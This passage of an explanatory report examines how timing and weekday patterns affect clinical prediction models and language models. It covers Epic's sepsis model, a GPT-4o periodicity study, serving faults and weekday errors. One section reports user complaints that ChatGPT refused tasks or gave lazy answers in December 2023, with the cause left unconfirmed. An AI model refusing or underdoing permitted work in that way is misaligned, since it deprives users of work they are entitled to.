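That fall comes from a comparison with the previous year, so other changes could have contributed. A trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland provides better evidence. Between January and September 2022, staff phoned a random selection of patients whose predicted chance of missing an appointment was at least 15%, and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who needed it. The model that made these predictions did not use race or ethnicity. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that Black patients who received a call missed 36% fewer appointments than Black patients who did not.

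### When timing is a fair input

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the effects of timing as noise. A doctor who orders a test at 4 am has usually examined the patient and heard their complaint. The record may contain little else about what the doctor thought, so discarding the hour loses information about the doctor's judgement. Timing can help an insurer forecast costs, or give a researcher without test results a rough measure of patients' health.

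This is a good argument for using timing in forecasts. But the weekday predicts death without causing it, so moving a test from Sunday to Wednesday would lower the predicted risk of death without helping the patient. The forecast is also accurate only while doctors and clinics keep the habits it depends on.

Those habits differ between hospitals. If nurses at a hospital took blood from every inpatient at 4 am, a test at that hour would show only that the patient had stayed overnight. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals where they collected it.

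A single hospital can also change its schedule. If the hospital in the first example opened its clinics on Sundays and added 5,000 routine tests there, the death rate after a normal Sunday result would fall from 8.4% to 2.9%. A model trained on the old records would still predict 8.4%, almost three times the true rate, although nobody's health had changed. The hospital would have to retrain the model on new records.

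The problem is most serious when a model advises the same doctors whose behaviour it uses as evidence. Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, is meant to warn staff that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how well such models work before doctors act. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, gives the Epic model's accuracy as 87% overall, 63% using only data recorded before doctors suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data recorded before they ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says the model did no better than a coin toss at that early stage.

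The commentary states that the model had learned doctors' suspicions, but Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said only that her team suspected this, in a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics. The original version of the model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who prescribes them has often already thought of infection. The signs of suspicion here are treatments and orders more than days of the week, but the problem is the same. An alert that depends on a doctor's suspicion comes too late to prompt it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covers two county emergency departments in 2023, reports a median warning time of zero minutes before sepsis began.

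Epic's second version, released in 2022, depends much less on what doctors have already done. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Each system had adjusted the model to its own records, but the alert score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was still 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another. Differences in their patients and in how their staff work could explain some of this gap. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

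A model can make good use of staff behaviour by alerting staff to a concern that a colleague already has. The CONCERN early warning system is designed to do this. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* reports that nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check and document more, but doctors rarely look at those notes. CONCERN turns the pattern of documentation into a risk score for the whole care team. Its usefulness depends on nurses keeping the same documentation habits. If a hospital required hourly notes on every patient, frequent notes would no longer be a sign of concern.

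Using doctors' behaviour as evidence could also introduce racial bias. If doctors are slower to order tests for Black patients who are equally ill, a model that treats an order as a sign of danger will underrate those patients' risk. Unequal care would then distort the model's inputs, rather than the label as it did in the hospital cost score. None of these studies of test timing measured whether this happens.

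## Weekly patterns in language models

A language model could have three unrelated problems with days of the week. It might do worse work on some days, name certain days too often when any day would do, or state the wrong weekday for a date. Only the first has a dedicated study, which reported that GPT-4o's score on a physics problem varied in daily and weekly cycles. Random variation could explain most or all of that pattern. There is little evidence about which days models name, and their mistakes about weekdays have several plausible causes.

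### A physics problem every three hours

For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They kept the model version, settings and instructions the same throughout, and collected 6,930 answers.

The problem came from the German Physics Olympiad and was to work out how long two batteries can power two light bulbs when wired in different ways. GPT-4o had to pick out the correct statements from a list of four, only one of which was true. It earned 0.25 points for each statement it judged correctly, so ticking statements at random would earn 0.5 on average. GPT-4o averaged 0.632, and its scores did not rise or fall overall during the three months.

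The researchers averaged each set of ten answers and searched the averages for cycles using Fourier analysis, which treats a series of measurements as a sum of regular waves, such as one that repeats daily and another that repeats weekly. The analysis estimates how much of the variance, or spread, of the averages each wave accounts for. They then shuffled the averages into a random order 1,000 times, which removes any real cycle, and repeated the analysis each time. They counted a wave as significant if it was stronger than the wave of the same length in 95% of the shuffled versions.

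Six waves passed this test. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the ten-answer averages and moved the score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wave closest to a week lasted 7.3 days and alone moved the score only between about 0.62 and 0.65.

None of the six waves had a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff think this is because the daily rhythm changes over the week, for example by being weaker at weekends. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces two waves, with frequencies of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day. Their periods are 21 and 28 hours, and one of the six waves had a period of 21 hours.

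### How much of the cycle could be chance

Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an average of ten scores has a standard error of 0.26/√10, or about 0.08. Even if GPT-4o never changed, most averages would fall between about 0.47 and 0.79.

This sampling noise alone would give the averages a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. Their actual variance, calculated from the strengths of the six waves and their 20.3% share, was about 0.0069. If real cycles had made up a fifth of the variance, it would have been about 0.0083. The data could still contain a small cycle, but sampling noise would account for nearly all of the variance.

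The number of tests is another problem. The analysis tested about 87 wavelengths, each with a 5% chance of passing if there was no cycle, so about four should have passed by chance. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass roughly a quarter of the time. Each of the six waves accounted for between 3% and 4% of the variance, so four chance passes of that size would add up to at least 12%.

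The waves also match the predicted periods only loosely.

| Observed period | Nearest prediction for a daily rhythm that varies weekly |
|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 7 days |
| 5.5 days | 7 days |
| 30.9 hours | 28 hours |
| 21.0 hours | 21 hours |
| 9.6 hours | 8.4 or 11.2 hours |
| 8.6 hours | 8.4 hours |

Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the mismatches to the limited precision of the method. This is reasonable for the 5.5-day wave, because the analysis used stretches of about 22 days, which are too short to separate similar periods well. But the 9.6-hour wave is a poor match. The researchers calculated that a twice-daily rhythm with a weekly variation would produce waves of 9.2 and 10.6 hours, but their formula gives 11.2 and 12.9. A more complicated weekly pattern could produce a wave near 9.6 hours, or near almost any other period, so the match would not be good evidence.

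Even if the cycle is real, it might be specific to this problem. GPT-4o often got the problem partly wrong, so small changes in the model could affect its score more than they would on a task it nearly always gets right.

No direct replication appears to have been published. The closest test is in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which ran one task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, but the quality of its results was fairly stable. More runs failed on Monday (five) and Wednesday (four), which the paper considers normal fluctuation. Data from one weekend is not enough to rule out a weekly cycle.

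A simpler test would be to calculate the average score for each hour of the week from the first half of the public GPT-4o data and check whether those averages predict the scores in the second half. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend that other researchers spread their measurements evenly over at least one full week. This is sensible even if the cycle turns out to be chance, because other things can change a model's performance from one day to the next.

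### Server load and faulty servers

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that any weekly cycle comes from server load. People use chatbots most during working hours on weekdays. To keep response times down, a company could shorten the input, send some requests to a compressed version of the model, or let the model choose from fewer words, any of which could make answers worse. But the researchers did not measure load and had no evidence that OpenAI did any of these things, so the explanation is a conjecture. The faster weekend responses in *Agents of Discovery* suggest that load varies over the week, but not that it affects quality.

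Server load can unintentionally change a model's answers. Servers process requests in batches, and busy servers tend to use larger ones. The batch size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model set to always choose its most probable word still gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts. This explains why answers vary, but gives no clear reason for them to be worse on a busy day.

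Faults in the servers can lower quality more directly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three that affected Claude that summer:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how the system spread its load then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.
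- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions.
- Another change exposed a fault in the software that finds the most probable next words. It sometimes discarded the best one, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed only the faults. But a fault that appears only with certain batch sizes could easily vary with daily and weekly usage. A fault's timing can also look like a day-of-week effect by chance. The worst hour for misdirected requests was on a Sunday, so someone comparing Claude's daily performance during those weeks might have concluded that it was worse at weekends.

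Anthropic had a similar problem in March and April 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three changes to Anthropic's programming tool caused weeks of complaints, although the underlying model stayed the same. Each change affected different users at different times.

Users may sometimes get a different model from the one they requested. Parikh tested 96 combinations of model and hosting company on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that run open models. He compared their one-word answers to simple questions with those of 94 known models. Ninety-two of the combinations matched the advertised model, but one host was running Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the host, four of ten requests for Maverick went to that host. If the choice depended on how busy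 each host was, the model's apparent ability could vary over the day or week.

These cases show that serving, the process of running a finished model for its users, can change the quality of answers. If server load causes a weekly cycle, the cycle does not come from the training data or labels, and retraining the model would not remove it. Tschisgale and Wulff propose comparing commercial services with a model that researchers run on their own computers. If load is the cause, the cycle should disappear when no other users share the machine.

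### A slow December

A model could also behave differently depending on the date it is given. In December 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it was refusing tasks or giving lazy answers. Some wondered whether it had learned from its training text that people work less in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was not intentional.

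Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested whether the date affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He gave the model the same programming task with instructions that set the date in either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. According to figures quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 5%. If the month made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in four million experiments.

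CIO Dive reported that other people had trouble repeating the result. One of them, the researcher Ian Arawjo, could not reproduce it and considered the difference too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. Lynch's test compared only two months on one task. Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers, so the experiment does not show that December is special or that the model had learned about holidays. A better test would include all 12 months and several tasks, and measure the quality of the answers as well as their length.

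In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). The cause of the complaints about ChatGPT's laziness remains unconfirmed.

The same mechanism could produce a weekday effect if a model received the date and had learned to associate weekends with less work. It probably does not explain the GPT-4o results, because the researchers' instructions did not include a date. Parikh later asked models for the date without supplying it, and he does not list GPT-4o among those that could give it.

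### Which days models name

There appears to be no sound published count of which weekdays language models choose. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models 96 one-word questions, including ones requesting a colour, a tree and a holiday, but no question requested a day of the week. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did ask models for a randomly selected weekday, but it scored how many different valid answers they gave, which doesn't show which day they chose most often.

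*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) included tasks on days and dates, such as giving a random date in June, but measured only how spread out the answers were. Training models to answer other kinds of question more randomly, such as choosing a fruit or a country, also made their choices of days and dates more varied. If models do strongly prefer one day, that preference may therefore be fairly easy to reduce.

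*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) reports the most suggestive figures, from an experiment on scheduling meetings. The researchers told Google's PaLM 2-L to write a message proposing a particular day, then had the model read the message and identify the day. Guessing among seven days would be right 14% of the time.

| Day the model had to propose | Day correctly identified |
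|---|---|
| Monday | 53% |
| Tuesday | 38% |
| Wednesday | 25% |
| Thursday | 31% |
| Friday | 26% |
| Saturday | 12% |
| Sunday | 16% |

The researchers suspect that the model ignored instructions to propose a weekend because meetings in its training text are usually on working days. It might have written "Monday" when told to propose Saturday, but it might also have written "Saturday" correctly and then misread it. A model that answered "Monday" to every message would score 100% for Monday and zero for the other days, whatever days the messages named. Checking which day each message named would separate the two kinds of error.

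What counts as a bias depends on the request. If someone asks for a random day of the week, each day should appear one time in seven. For a business meeting, choosing Tuesday more often than Sunday makes sense. For a story, a reasonable comparison would be how often human writers mention each day in similar stories.

Researchers could build such a comparison from ordinary web text. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used 49,678 short excerpts that end with the name of a weekday, though its purpose was to study what happens inside a model. Even a reliable count of human usage might not predict which day a model names most often. In Parikh's census, the models' most frequent answer was also the word most common in human usage, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories.

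### Why models get the weekday wrong

A language model has no built-in clock, so it can only give today's date reliably if someone supplies it. Companies often add hidden text before a user's message, and this text may include the date. In October 2026 Parikh asked models for the date through OpenRouter with no other instructions. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date, but the newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 could not. Mistral Small 3.2, running on Mistral's own service, gave invented dates from 2024 and 2025. A model with the wrong date will usually give the wrong weekday too, even if it can match dates to weekdays perfectly.

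Even when a model has the right date, it still has to recall or calculate the day of the week. For example, 1 January 2026 was a Thursday, and 4 July came 184 days later. Dividing 184 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so 4 July 2026 was a Saturday. Miscounting by one would give Friday or Sunday instead.

A plausible conjecture is that language models make some weekday errors by repeating the weekday a date had in another year. A normal year has 52 weeks and one day, so the same date moves forward one weekday each year, or two after a leap day. The training text may contain many statements that 4 July 2025 was a Friday, and a model that repeats this weekday for 2026 will be one day out. A model can avoid such mistakes by running a short calendar program, or reduce them by working through the calculation in writing.

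The way software splits a date into tokens may also cause errors. A date written as 23041616 can break into pieces that do not match the day, month and year. *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on 190 questions with dates in seven formats. The models answered 57% correctly when the date looked like "1616, April 23", but only 31% when it gave the year and the day of the year, as in "1616/113".

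The researchers attribute part of the difference to tokens, but the second format is also rarer and harder to interpret. None of the questions asked for a weekday, so the results are only indirect evidence about weekday errors. Newer models may also do much better.

### How a model represents the days

A model could also make errors if it did not clearly distinguish neighbouring days. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which it changes at each layer. Earlier researchers found that the lists for the seven days of the week form a rough circle, in calendar order. This raised the possibility that the circle is continuous, like a clock face, with late Monday evening partway between Monday and Tuesday.

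Gupta and colleagues tested this idea on three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, and reported results mainly for Llama. They gave the model sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved its internal numbers for the weekday around the circle in small, equal steps. The model's predictions for the next words changed little near each day but quickly between days. The model therefore seems to represent the days as seven separate states.

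The researchers then tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day, using sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday". Changing the hour moved the model's numbers by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. When the researchers pushed the numbers towards the next day, the train departure time the model predicted barely changed. Pushing them in a direction that did reflect the hour changed the prediction by one to two hours.

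Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days either. A sentence saying that a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday mostly changed how strongly the model represented a day, instead of producing a representation halfway between the two. The excerpts from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days.

These results make it less likely that a model outputs Tuesday instead of Monday because its internal representation of Monday has gradually drifted. A small disturbance should leave the day unchanged, and a larger one should switch it to another day. Errors may therefore come more often from an earlier step, such as using the wrong date or miscounting. This is an inference, because the experiments examined how models represent a weekday they have already read, not how they work one out from a date. The three models are also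 small, and larger ones may represent the days differently.
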